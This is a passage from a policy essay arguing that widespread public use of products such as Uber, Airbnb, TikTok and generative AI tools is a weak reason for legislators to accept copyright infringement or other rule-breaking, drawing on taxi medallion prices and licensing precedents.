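| White House (recommendations, 2026) | would leave it to the courts |

The timing of copyright exceptions that can cover AI training weakens the idea that widespread use will persuade legislators. Japan, the European Union and Singapore passed theirs to attract research and investment before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when few people outside the industry used generative AI. Since hundreds of millions of people began using the tools, Britain has backed away from a similar exception, and Australia ruled one out in October 2025.

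### Whether wide use is a reason to accept a practice

Politicians sometimes give way to a popular product, and the best argument that they should is that people come to depend on it. Cerys Davies (2026), in *After ban threats, TikTok touts a $12 billion boost to California businesses*, interviewed Brandon Hurst, who sells up to 5,000 plants a week through TikTok and employs 13 people. Hurst said the business would have closed without TikTok. The $12 billion figure comes from a consulting firm's data that TikTok was promoting, but there are plainly many people like Hurst, and they did nothing wrong by using a service that was legal when they joined.

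Kang instead argues that breaking a rule can reveal that it is bad. Cities had limited the number of taxis since the 1930s, and over time the limits came to protect taxi owners more than passengers. Few people knew the rules existed, so nobody campaigned against them. If Uber had waited for permission, regulators would probably have refused, and passengers would never have found out what they were missing. On this view, an illegal launch works like a trial period, after which the public can judge for or against the company.

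Widespread use of a product is a poor referendum on the law because the people who use the product are often not the people it harms. A New York taxi medallion, the permit needed to run a cab, sold for more than $1 million in 2013 and less than $200,000 by 2016. Some of the people who lost that money were wealthy investors who had profited from the shortage of cabs, but others were drivers who had borrowed to buy a single medallion. A tenant whose rent went up because of Airbnb may never have used it. A novelist who doesn't use ChatGPT can still have a book copied to train it.

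Kang's argument also depends on whether the rule mainly protects existing businesses from competition, as a limit on the number of taxis does. Copyright stops people from copying a book but lets anyone write a competing one, so his argument does little to help a company that downloaded pirated novels it could have bought. It is more useful against Judge Chhabria's theory of market dilution, which would protect novelists from competition by new books that copy nothing.

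Rivals who obey the law also lose. At first, Uber used only licensed limousine drivers, and when Lyft started sending out unlicensed ones, Uber lobbied cities to prosecute. Its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called each Lyft ride a "criminal misdemeanor". When the cities did not stop Lyft, Uber copied it. Licensed Dutch drivers had the same complaint about UberPop, whose prices were low partly because its drivers avoided the cost of permits and equipment. Similarly, AI companies that pay for their training material, as Adobe did, compete with companies that spent that money on other things.

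If governments accept whatever has already spread, companies have a strong reason to spread their products before anyone can check what they are doing. Pollman and Barry think this can improve the law when a company's interests happen to match the public's, but they warn that a company will push for whatever suits it, whether or not the public benefits. The public may also judge a product too early. New Yorkers needed years to see what Airbnb did to their buildings, and AI's effect on new novelists could take at least as long to show.

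Users' reliance is a good reason to keep a product available, or to give people time before it is withdrawn, but a much weaker reason to let the company keep what it gained by copying without permission. Legislators can protect users without letting the company keep those gains. The 1909 licence for piano rolls did this for new songs only. India's committee asked for payment for past training as well. Its plan would let people keep using the tools and would remove much of the advantage of having copied first, though it would also deny authors the right to refuse.
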